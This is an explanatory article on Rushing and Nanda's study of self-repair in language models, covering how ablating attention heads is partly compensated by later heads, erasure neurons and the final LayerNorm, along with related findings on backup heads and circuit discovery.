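# Rushing and Nanda's study of self-repair in language models

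## What self-repair is and how Rushing and Nanda measure it

Self-repair occurs when a researcher disables one part of a language model and later parts change their output in a way that partly makes up for the loss. The prediction therefore suffers less than the size of the missing contribution would suggest. The model's weights stay the same, and the adjustment happens within a single pass through the network.

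Self-repair matters mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the workings of its parts. A standard experiment in this field is ablation, in which researchers replace the output of one part during a run and measure how much worse the prediction gets. With self-repair, the prediction can stay almost the same even when the ablated part does a great deal in the intact model, so researchers can't conclude from a small change that the part does little.

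Researchers first observed self-repair in 2022, in one narrow language task, and found it again in 2023 when they removed whole layers from a larger model. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda asked whether models also self-repair when a single attention head, a much smaller unit than a layer, is removed, and whether they do so on ordinary text like their training data. Cody Rushing, of the University of Texas at Austin, ran the experiments, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, supervised. The paper appeared in July 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

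### How a logit adds up

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

The model keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each position in the text. It starts as a representation of the token at that position, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, and the label L10H7 means head 7 in layer 10. Each layer also contains an MLP, which works on one position at a time and outputs the sum of the outputs of thousands of neurons. Heads and neurons only add vectors to the stream, so the final stream is a sum with one term per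 component.

To get from the stream to the logits, the model divides the stream by a scaling factor proportional to the stream's size (this is the final normalization, LayerNorm or a close relative) and compares the result with a fixed direction for each token. Write C₁ to Cₙ for the outputs of the components, S for the scaling factor and u for the direction that belongs to the correct next token. Then, apart from a constant:

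logit = u · (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / S = u·C₁/S + u·C₂/S + … + u·Cₙ/S

Each term on the right is the direct effect of one component. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, which multiplies that token's odds by about 1.65 if all other logits stay the same. The direct effect excludes what the head contributes by passing information to later components.

S depends on the whole residual stream, so an ablation shifts it a little, and the sum holds exactly only for the run S was taken from. Rushing and Nanda compute all direct effects with S from the intact run. Their measure of self-repair therefore includes any effect of the shift in S, along with the changes in later heads and neurons.

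They also centre the logits by subtracting their average over the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so without centring, an ablation that raised all logits by 0.3 would look like 0.3 of repair to the correct token even though the prediction was the same.

### What to put in the head's place

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so an ablation has to replace the output with something. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this noisy and objected that zero is arbitrary, since later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant background. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference texts.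 This keeps the constant part of the head's output and removes the part that varies from one text to the next.

Rushing and Nanda mostly use resample ablation. They run the model on an unrelated training text, store the head's output, and insert it into the run under study. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues call this probably the most principled option, because every inserted value is one that the component really produces. The method is noisy, since a single unrelated text can skew the result, so one has to average over a fair number of them.

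The choice of replacement can matter a lot. In one test, *Through the Looking Glass* kept a small circuit and replaced everything outside it. The model's prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled outputs. Zeros made the circuit look better than it was because they also removed the components that had been working against the prediction.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which is that none of these methods lets the experimenter choose how much signal to remove. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on a false statement with otherwise identical wording. The value 3 then carries no information about truth. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement takes it well past the "false" value, and doing so on the false statement strengthens the "false" signal. Resampling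 sets the neuron to whatever value it has on the donor text. Rushing and Nanda's numbers therefore average over many removals of unknown strength. This is hard to correct for afterward because ordinary text has no matched pairs from which to calculate the strength.

### Three earlier findings

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while working out how GPT-2 Small handles indirect object identification. In a prompt such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with the name that occurs only once, Anna. They scored the model by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's, and the difference averaged 3.56. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name mover heads, attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

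Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all the name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They searched again for heads that directly influenced the output and found eight that had taken over the copying, which they named backup name mover heads. Four of these behave much like the original name movers. The other four follow various patterns, and one of them seems to track the subject of the sentence.

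Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment with zero ablation and a fresh set of prompts. When they removed the name movers, the margin between the two names dropped from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11 percent. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads, already 0.57 in the intact model, rose to 1.68. To test whether this rise helped preserve the margin, they removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the rise did help, but the drop was only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backup heads' contribution, perhaps because other components adjusted in turn.

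McGrath and colleagues studied a larger model and removed larger components. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 factual prompts (for example, which sport did the baseball player Honus Wagner play?) and removed entire attention layers by resampling. In their worked examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the removal, and MLP layers near the output, which had been lowering the logit of the model's favoured token, lowered it less. Across all prompts, the two responses together restored roughly 70 percent of the lost logit at the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. The compensation tracked the loss most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variance and came almost entirely from the MLP layers. They named the increased contribution from later attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster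 that grows new heads.

The third finding is a mechanism that explains some of the repair. *Copy Suppression*, which Rushing and Nanda co-wrote with McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), studied L10H7, a head in GPT-2 Small that mostly lowers the logits of particular tokens. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. L10H7 detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. If an ablation removes the components that copy "love", L10H7 stops suppressing it, and the logit of "love" recovers part of what the ablation removed.

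The same thing happens with names. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much the direct effect of each later component rose. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39 percent of the total rise. The backup heads work differently. They attend more to the names and copy them once the name movers are ablated.

These percentages can't be compared directly. The 5 percent is a loss that remained, the 70 percent is a loss recovered after removing a whole layer, and the 39 percent is one mechanism's share of the repair in a single task. They also don't show how much, if at all, a model compensates for removing a single head on arbitrary text.

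### The measure

Rushing and Nanda's procedure is a subtraction. For a given position in the text they record the correct next token's logit and the head's direct effect on it. They run the model again with the head's output resampled and record both quantities once more. If no later component used the head's output, and S stayed put, the logit would change by exactly as much as the head's direct effect did. Whatever is left over is self-repair:

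self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablating the head lowers its direct effect by about 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The resampled head still produces an output, but that output comes from unrelated text, and there is no particular reason for it to point towards the correct token. Its direct effect is usually close to zero, so the change in direct effect is close to minus the original direct effect. This is why Rushing and Nanda often plot the original value instead.

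The table applies the formula to their example and to four invented cases, assuming each time that the new direct effect is exactly zero.

| Case | Head's direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial repair (the paper's example) | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| No repair | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Overcorrection | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| Downstream breakage | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Repair of a head that opposed the correct token | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

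A negative result can mean two things, depending on the sign of the head's original direct effect. If the head was lowering the correct token's logit, removing it should raise the logit. Self-repair makes that rise smaller than expected, which gives a negative result. If the head was raising the logit, a negative result means that the logit fell by more than the head's own contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components depended on the head and did worse without it. They do not study these cases.

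A positive total can still include breakage. If some later components make up 0.4 on a token while others lose 0.3, the formula gives 0.1, which understates the 0.4 of repair.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) applies the same kind of subtraction to groups of heads. It compares the heads' summed direct contribution with the loss that actually follows their removal, and splits the gap into weaker copy suppression, a response from other components, and the final normalization. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the gap was 0.97 logits, and the response from other components accounted for 0.51 of that.

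The measure's main weakness is that it only captures the repair of direct effects on the correct token. Many heads affect the output through later heads. For instance, some earlier heads help the name movers find the right name by steering their attention away from the repeated one. If a researcher ablates one of these earlier heads and another head fully takes over its role, the logit does not change. The ablated head had almost no direct effect to begin with, so its direct effect does not change either, and the formula returns zero even though the repair was perfect. Rushing and Nanda call the restriction to direct effects a strong limitation and leave open whether their findings apply to other kinds of repair.

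A smaller problem is that the measure tracks only the correct token's logit, while probabilities depend on all the logits. Centring removes only a shift that all the logits share, so the correct token's logit may recover fully even as another token's logit rises above it. Wang and colleagues' measure, the difference between the logits of two names, would detect this, but it requires an obvious competing token, which ordinary text seldom provides.

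Ahmad and colleagues add that a component's direct effect is a less reliable guide to its role the further the component is from the output. They think this is why every compensating component found in earlier studies is in the late layers. If they are right, self-repair appears concentrated in late layers partly because direct effect is a more reliable measure there, and compensation among early components could be common but unmeasured.

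## Removing one head at a time across ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda applied their measure to every attention head in several models, using text from The Pile, a large public dataset that was also the Pythia models' training data. They resample-ablated one head at a time, using 1 million tokens for the Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, and fewer tokens for the others, such as Llama-7B.

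Rushing and Nanda averaged the results in two ways. The simpler average covers all tokens, but most heads do very little on most tokens. For example, a head that copies names contributes nothing in a passage without names, so removing it there leaves nothing to repair. To compare models, they therefore averaged over only the 2 percent of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest, or 20,000 tokens out of a million.

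This filter shows each head's main function more clearly, but it leaves out tokens on which the head strongly lowers the correct token's logit. It also gives every head its own sample, so averages for two heads come from different text. The chosen tokens are also unusual, so the filtered averages are a poor guide to the typical token. When one head strongly raises the correct token's logit, other components probably do too, and Rushing and Nanda expect the final normalization, which is one source of repair, to have a stronger effect in that situation.

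### Reading the plot

The main plot has one point per head, with the head's average direct effect on the horizontal axis and the average change in the correct token's logit after ablation on the vertical axis.

Heads that get no repair lie on the line y = −x, because the logit falls by the full direct effect. Fully repaired heads lie on the x-axis, because the logit does not change. Points between the two are partially repaired heads. The example head from the previous section sits at (0.5, −0.2), and its height above the line, 0.3, is the self-repair. Points above the x-axis are overcorrections, and points below the line are cases of downstream breakage. (All this is for heads that favour the correct token. For heads that oppose it, the plot is upside down.)

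In Pythia-1B, many heads fall between the line and the axis. Rushing and Nanda drew the same plot for Pythia-410M, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B, and concluded that self-repair of single heads occurs across model families and sizes. On the filtered tokens, they found self-repair in many later layers, with large differences between heads.

Some of the partially repaired heads in Pythia-1B are in the last layer. This is odd because Pythia-1B computes each layer's heads and MLP in parallel from the same input, so no head or MLP comes after a last-layer head, and only the final normalization could compensate for its removal.

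### Imperfect and noisy

Self-repair usually makes up for only part of the effect of removing a single head. Even when the model partly repairs the damage, removing the head still causes a small but noticeable loss on average.

The amount of repair also varies widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda selected four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. On average, the model partly makes up for the loss of L22H11 or L20H6, but on some tokens the repair is negligible, and on others it exceeds the head's entire direct effect, so the correct token's logit ends up higher without the head than with it.

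The other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, show no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in logit. This is surprising for L20H14 because its direct effect is substantial, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may repair the loss almost completely. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, discussed below, describes a similar mismatch between two measures of importance in much smaller models. McGrath and colleagues had already seen a weak relation when they removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had hoped that removing single heads would give cleaner results, but it did not.

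Four selected heads can show that such patterns exist, but not how common they are. Some of the scatter probably comes from resample ablation, which is noisy on a single token. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Ahmad and colleagues dispute this, arguing that ablation merely releases an opposition already present in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda reject a single rule such as "late heads are 70 percent repaired" because the heads differ too much. Percentages can also be extreme on individual tokens. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.01 and the logit rises by 0.2 when the head is removed. The self-repair is 0.21, or 2,100 percent of the direct effect, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. Capping every value between 0 and 100 percent prevents this but makes the average ambiguous. A capped average of 40 percent could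 mean that the model recovers 40 percent of the loss on every token, or that it recovers all of the loss on four tokens in ten and none on the rest.

### Can researchers still find circuits?

Researchers often use ablation to find the circuit, the small set of components that produces a behaviour. If self-repair hides the effect of removing a component, they may leave that component out of the circuit.

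Rushing and Nanda think the damage is limited because a researcher deciding whether a head belongs in a circuit needs to know only whether it matters. They also think importance is extremely heavy-tailed, with a few components mattering far more than the rest. Suppose two heads have true effects of 2.0 and 1.0 and all others are below 0.05. If repair hides 70 percent of the two large effects, they will measure 0.6 and 0.3, still well above the others.

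Rushing and Nanda caution that repair may be complete, or more than complete, on some narrow tasks or with some tools. They also note that if the model repairs the loss of some heads much more fully than others, a researcher may misclassify heads near the cutoff.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, also supports the heavy tail. It reports that head importance follows a power law and that researchers in one study could remove 70 to 90 percent of the heads in BERT, an older language model, with little loss. But much of this evidence comes from ablation, the method in question, and a head may look dispensable because another head compensates for its removal. The review describes a procedure that partly addresses this problem, in which researchers remove the least important heads one by one and remeasure the remaining heads after each removal.

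The argument does badly on the indirect object task, which is a harder test. Gong and colleagues found that in the intact GPT-2 Small, the three name movers directly contribute 2.52 logits to the 2.57-logit margin between the two names. Yet removing all three reduces the margin by only 0.28, because backup heads compensate. Removing the earlier heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name reduces it by 1.31, more than four times as much, so ablation alone makes the heads that contribute most to the answer look minor.

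Removing the name movers and the backups together shows what the separate ablations miss:

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses when removed singly | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Either group can largely cover for the other, so the margin falls substantially only when both are gone.

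Ye found a similar pattern in four-layer transformers trained to sort numbers. Removing one of a set of redundant components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing the whole set lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. This ratio overstates the interaction because it compares the joint loss with the average loss from one component, not with the sum of the losses. Gong and colleagues' factor of 1.9, measured in a pretrained language model, uses the sum.

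### Finding the backups

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for heads that become important only once others are gone. The researcher supplies a primary set, here the three name movers. For each remaining head, the method measures the effect of ablating it in the intact model, then its effect when the primary set is already missing, and subtracts:

score = (effect with the primary set removed) − (effect in the intact model)

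The "effect" is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer, and a shift shared by all logits adds nothing to it.

Why can't one find backups by studying the intact model more carefully? Gong and colleagues give a small counterexample. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, and let b be the activity of a perfect backup. Suppose their combined push towards the answer is

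push = q + (1 − q)·b

When the primary set is present, the push is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is zero, as it would be for a head irrelevant to the task. The backup becomes essential when the primary set is missing, because the push then equals b.

Real backups are not this dormant, but subtracting a head's effect in the intact model from its effect after the removal still helps a lot. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set, which include eight known backups. They scored each ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation, 0.665 for the best gradient method applied to the intact model, and 0.758 for measuring effects only after the removal.

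The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers did. When they used these as the primary set, the score dropped to about 0.40.

The headline comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage because it uses zero ablation. With resample ablation, the score for single ablation rises to 0.691 and the score for conditional co-ablation rises to 0.961. Only four of the eight backups appear among the eight highest-ranked heads, so a researcher working down the list would meet several other heads before reaching the rest. The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues addressed this with a second reference set of five heads, chosen without removing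 anything, and conditional co-ablation still scored higher, at 0.983 against 0.444.

Finding good candidates may not require removing any heads. Ranking heads by how closely their activity in the intact model tracks that of the name movers scored 0.93. The counterexample concerns measurements of each head on its own, so it does not rule out this method.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues tested eight other models on repeated sequences, starting from the heads that continue the repetition. In all eight, also removing the heads their method chose did more damage than also removing random heads, but in three of them single ablation chose more damaging heads. The method also works only if the researcher already knows the primary set, and no other model has a documented list of backups to check the results against.

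In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat interchangeable components, such as a head and its backup, as inputs to an OR gate, where either input is enough. Corrupting one input has almost no effect, so standard methods recover only part of the gate, and those that rely on gradients miss it entirely. Chen and colleagues also run the reverse experiment, starting from a corrupted run and restoring one connection at a time. Restoring either input brings the signal back, so the method finds both.

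On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, the circuits found with both experiments reproduced the model's output about as well as the standard circuits of the same size, but removing them from the model did more damage than removing the standard ones. Rushing and Nanda's defence of circuit discovery is therefore reasonably sound if the aim is to find components that are sufficient for a behaviour, but it fails if the aim is to find everything one would have to remove to stop that behaviour.

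### Gradients inherit the problem

Large models have too many components to ablate one at a time, so researchers often estimate the effects of ablation from gradients, which give the slope of the output with respect to every component in a single backward pass. Self-repair can distort these estimates further.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which Nanda co-wrote, describes how a gradient-based estimate can miss a component when a later response cancels most of its direct effect. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the later response contributes −0.9, for a true total of 0.1. If the gradient slightly overestimates the response, at −1.0, the estimated total is zero and the component drops out of the ranking. The paper's remedy is to repeat the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation. Among the worst misses this corrected,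 two components had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is consistent with heavy cancellation. A third had no direct effect, so this explanation does not fit every case.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found another kind of compensation, inside a single attention head. A head divides its attention among earlier positions, with weights that sum to one. Suppose two positions each get a weight of 0.5 and carry the same information. If an ablation suppresses the attention score of one, its weight moves to the other and the head's output stays the same. The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Write sⱼ for the weight on position j and gⱼ for how strongly that weight affects the output. The slope with respect to the attention score of position j is

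sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

which is zero when all the positions that receive weight have the same g.

GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, flattens the attention weights when it computes the gradient, to approximate suppressing several scores at once. It also holds the normalization factor fixed and corrects for double counting where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. On a benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on the main score, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method with results on every task. The two methods performed about equally on the benchmark's other score, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts.

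The correction for attention seems to be the least important of the three changes. Edin and colleagues tested this on the related problem of identifying which input words matter most to an answer. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, one measure of accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the attention correction, to 0.37 without the fixed normalization, and to 0.09 without the correction for double counting.

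They also caution that a joint effect is not always the right effect to estimate. GIM assumes that a disturbance reaches all the interchangeable attention scores. If it reaches only one of them, the head does compensate, and the small estimate from an ordinary gradient is correct.

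## Two sources of repair, the final normalization and erasing neurons

Last-layer heads in Pythia-1B are partially repaired when ablated, even though no layers follow them, which suggests that the final normalization contributes to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda had originally expected later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of it. An ablation slightly changes the normalization's scaling factor S, which interpretability researchers often treat as a constant, and this small change can be enough to produce repair.

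### Repair without a reaction

In a model like Pythia-1B, the correct token's logit is u·R/S, where u is the token's unembedding vector, R is the final residual stream, and S is the scaling factor of the final normalization. If ablating a head in the last layer changes the head's output by ΔH and the scaling factor from S to S′, the new logit is u·(R + ΔH)/S′.

Direct effects use the original S, so the change in the head's direct effect is ΔDE = u·ΔH/S. The new logit therefore equals (S/S′)·(logit + ΔDE), and subtracting the old logit gives

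Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

If S stays the same, the first term is zero and the logit changes by exactly ΔDE. If S shrinks, the first term amplifies the whole existing logit. The second term amplifies the loss, but one head's direct effect is usually much smaller than the full logit, so the first term matters more.

Suppose the logit is 10, ΔDE is −0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The measured self-repair is 0.19, even though no component has responded to the ablation.

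Subtracting ΔDE from both sides isolates the repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)·(logit + ΔDE)

In the example, this is 0.02 × 9.5. The repair depends on the remaining logit and on how much the stream shrinks, and only slightly on the head's direct effect. If the head had contributed 0.1 and the stream had shrunk by the same proportion, the repair would have been 0.198, about twice the loss. This may explain some of the overcorrections on individual tokens.

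This kind of repair affects the measure more than the prediction, because the normalization rescales every logit. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 9.5 and the head has no effect on it. Removing the head lowers the correct token's logit to 9.5 too, and the rescaling then raises both to 9.69. The correct token's logit has recovered by 0.19, but the token has lost its lead of 0.5 over the rival. Rescaling can change the size of the gaps between tokens' logits but not the order of the tokens.

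The argument also covers RMSNorm, the variant of LayerNorm in the Llama models, which divides by the stream's size in the same way.

### Why the stream shrinks

The normalization can repair a positive logit only if the ablation shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it usually does because the outputs of different components are correlated. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream considerably, and the replacement output, which comes from unrelated text, is unlikely to point in that direction and restore the lost length.

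Suppose the rest of the stream has length 10 and the head's output has length 1, at an angle of 60 degrees to it. The full stream then has length 10.54. Zero ablation leaves 10, so S/S′ is 1.054. Resampling an output of length 1 at right angles to the rest leaves 10.05, a ratio of 1.048. If the original output had also been at right angles, resampling would have left the length unchanged, while zero ablation would still have shortened the stream slightly. Mean ablation usually falls between the two, because outputs that point in different directions partly cancel in the average.

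Rushing and Nanda tested this on L11H2, a last-layer head in Pythia-160M that they chose because it shows the effect well. They ablated it on 1 million tokens and kept the 2 percent where its direct effect was highest. S/S′ was above 1, meaning the stream shrank, on 90.66 percent of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75 percent with mean ablation, and 100 percent with zero ablation. These percentages don't measure how much it shrank.

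Zero ablation of another last-layer head in the same model shortened the stream substantially, by around 5 percent, without any selection of tokens. Rushing and Nanda do not find this surprising, since earlier work had shown that the stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, so late heads should contribute much of its length. Zero ablation of a last-layer head could also raise the correct token's logit on tokens where the head had been helping. The difference between ablation methods varies by head. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, zero ablation produces a much larger shift than the other methods, but for another, all three methods give similar ratios.

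### The 30 percent figure

For heads in earlier layers, later components can react too, so Rushing and Nanda split the total repair into three parts. They add up the changes in direct effect of all later heads, do the same for all later MLP layers, and assign whatever remains to the normalization:

self-repair = (change from later heads) + (change from later MLP layers) + (normalization)

Suppose the total repair is 0.40, of which later heads supply 0.10 and later MLP layers 0.12. The remaining 0.18 is attributed to the final normalization. This remainder includes the rescaling of the existing logit and of all the changes in direct effect. Models also normalize the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP, but any repair that starts there counts as a change in the later heads and MLPs.

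As a check, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head while holding all later components at their original outputs, once with the scaling factor free to change and once with it fixed. A significant part of the lost logit came back when the factor could change.

Rushing and Nanda then divided the normalization's repair on each token by the head's original direct effect. For each head, they used only the 2 percent of tokens with the highest direct effect, and they clipped every ratio to between 0 and 100 percent. The average ratio was around 30 percent in many layers of most of the models.

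Rushing and Nanda call this figure directional, meaning that it shows the effect exists and is sizeable but doesn't measure it precisely. The cap hides both overcorrections and tokens on which the normalization made the loss worse, so the average could be too high or too low. Because capped averages are ambiguous, Rushing and Nanda also report that on 30 percent of tokens the normalization's repair is larger than the head's entire direct effect.

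The 30 percent is calculated as a share of the head's direct effect, but the paper's introduction and discussion describe it as up to 30 percent of self-repair. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the total repair is 0.3, 30 percent of the direct effect is 0.15, or half of the repair, while 30 percent of the repair is 0.09. Rushing and Nanda softened the wording between the February and May 2024 versions, but the later version still has this discrepancy.

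### Models without LayerNorm

Studying models without the normalization is one way to check how much it matters. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the changing scaling factor with a constant, one normalization at a time, and trained the model further after each replacement. The resulting models' loss on a filtered version of The Pile was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. Heimersheim had earlier done this for GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) extends it to a model of similar size with a modified attention mechanism.

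Baroni and colleagues calculated each head's direct effect on the correct token in two ways. The first holds S fixed, as Rushing and Nanda do. The second subtracts the head's output from the final stream and recomputes S. The gap between the two results is the amount the normalization would repair if a researcher zero-ablated the head and no later component reacted.

In the original GPT-2 Small, the average gap was 49 percent of the average size of the recomputed effect (95 percent confidence interval, 30 to 66 percent). In the version without LayerNorm, the gap was zero, as it must be when S is constant. The 49 percent ignores sign, so it includes cases where the normalization makes a loss worse as well as cases where it repairs one. It also covers all tokens and corresponds to zero ablation, the method that tends to change S most. It therefore can't confirm the paper's 30 percent figure,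 but it shows that treating S as fixed can be a poor approximation for single heads.

Experiments on the same models show that an intact network already uses the scaling factor to control its confidence. Some neurons in the last MLP affect all logits about equally and seem to work mainly by changing S. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activity, the loss rose. Doing the same in the version without LayerNorm had no effect. That version was also overconfident, though the researchers suspect that these neurons' lost influence is only part of the reason.

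A natural next experiment is to repeat Rushing and Nanda's measurements in these models, where any remaining repair would have to come from heads and MLPs. The result would not transfer perfectly to ordinary GPT-2, because the extra training changes the network in other ways.

### Two tests from 2026

Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling could explain their success in finding backup heads by conditional co-ablation. They recorded the scaling factors of every normalization in the intact GPT-2 Small, including those before the final one, and held them fixed during the ablations. The score for recovering the eight known backup heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

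The backups kept about 81 percent of the growth in their effects, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. So rescaling accounts for some of the backups' apparent growth, but it mostly adds noise that makes other heads look like backups. The lost 19 percent is a share of the growth in the effect of ablating eight particular heads on one task after three others were removed, with the effect measured as a variance over all logits, so it is not another estimate of the normalization's share of repair.

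Ahmad and colleagues ran a different test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had the models classify statements as true or false, and changed the activity of one or two neurons that contributed heavily to the answer. Some later neurons that had lowered the correct answer's score then lowered it less or raised it. Rescaling alone can't change a neuron's effect from lowering the score to raising it, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

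They measured the size of the final residual stream on 50 pairs of statements per model to find the most that rescaling could explain. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B had a contribution of −2.86 on true statements, which rose by 6.94 under the strongest intervention. The stream also grew, so the normalization scaled contributions to 0.89 times their previous size. That would raise the neuron's contribution by 0.315, or 4.5 percent of the observed change. This was the largest share among the three neurons they examined, one per model. In half of the comparisons, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change.

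The 4.5 percent figure doesn't contradict the 30 percent figure. Ahmad and colleagues swapped a signal for its opposite, and strengthened the opposite signal in the more extreme settings, whereas an ordinary ablation removes the signal. Their interventions often left the stream about as long as before, or longer. They also divided by the response of a single neuron selected as a clear example, while Rushing and Nanda divided by the direct effect of the ablated head. Ahmad and colleagues measured the gap between the "true" and "false" answers, which rescaling affects less than it affects one large logit. They accept that deleting a signal shrinks the stream, and they recommend controlling for the shrinkage in that case.

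### Safer ablations

An ablation can put the model in a state that no real input would produce, so Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the stream's length most, or freezing the normalization during the ablation. In the worked example above, freezing S would make the logit fall by the full 0.5. The measured repair would then be zero, which is correct when testing whether any component reacted. A test of how much the ablation harms the model's output should leave S free, because the rescaling is part of what the model does.

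They also suggest path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes through the network. For example, a researcher can change what one later head receives from the component while everything else receives the original output. This disturbs the model less than replacing the output everywhere.

Gong and colleagues' results support the advice on zero ablation. Of the four kinds of replacement they tried, zeros gave the worst recovery of backup heads and mean ablation gave the best, both for single ablation (0.603 versus 0.753) and for their own method (0.941 versus 0.974). But these results come from one circuit, and mean ablation still shrank the residual stream on nearly all the selected tokens for L11H2.

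Holding the normalization factor fixed may improve gradient-based estimates less. Baroni and colleagues compared such estimates with real interventions on the indirect object task and found that the estimates were no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm. Edin and colleagues got better results by holding the factor fixed when they computed gradients, but they tested other tasks and applied other corrections at the same time.

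### Erasure and anti-erasure

The second source of repair involves components that do react. McGrath and colleagues had found that late MLP layers partly cancel what earlier components write, an effect they called erasure. Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible.

In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds x to a token's logit. A later component that depends on it contributes −0.7x, so the net gain is 0.3x. Zero-ablating the early component removes its x, but the later component then has nothing to cancel and its −0.7x disappears too, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The measure compares this with a fall of x and counts the 0.7x difference as self-repair. They call this anti-erasure. Copy suppression heads produce the same effect, because they stop lowering a token's logit when the prediction they were suppressing disappears.

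Repair requires the later component to depend on the earlier one. If both instead respond to a third component further upstream, ablating the earlier one leaves the later one's −0.7x in place, so the logit falls by the full x and there is no repair.

Anti-erasure differs from the work of a backup head in that nothing takes over the lost function. The later component just stops subtracting.

### Which neurons do it

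Rushing and Nanda first resample-ablated L10H11, a head in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160M. They kept the 2 percent of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most and, for each token, picked the neuron in that layer that repaired the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, as anti-erasure predicts. The layer as a whole almost always raised the logit, so measuring only the layer's total would have missed the erasure.

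They then tested one head with a large average direct effect in each of four models, this time selecting tokens by the head's direct effect. In Llama-7B, they ablated L30H8 and ranked the 11,008 neurons of the last MLP layer separately on each token. The top neuron made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. A few neurons also did much of the repair in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

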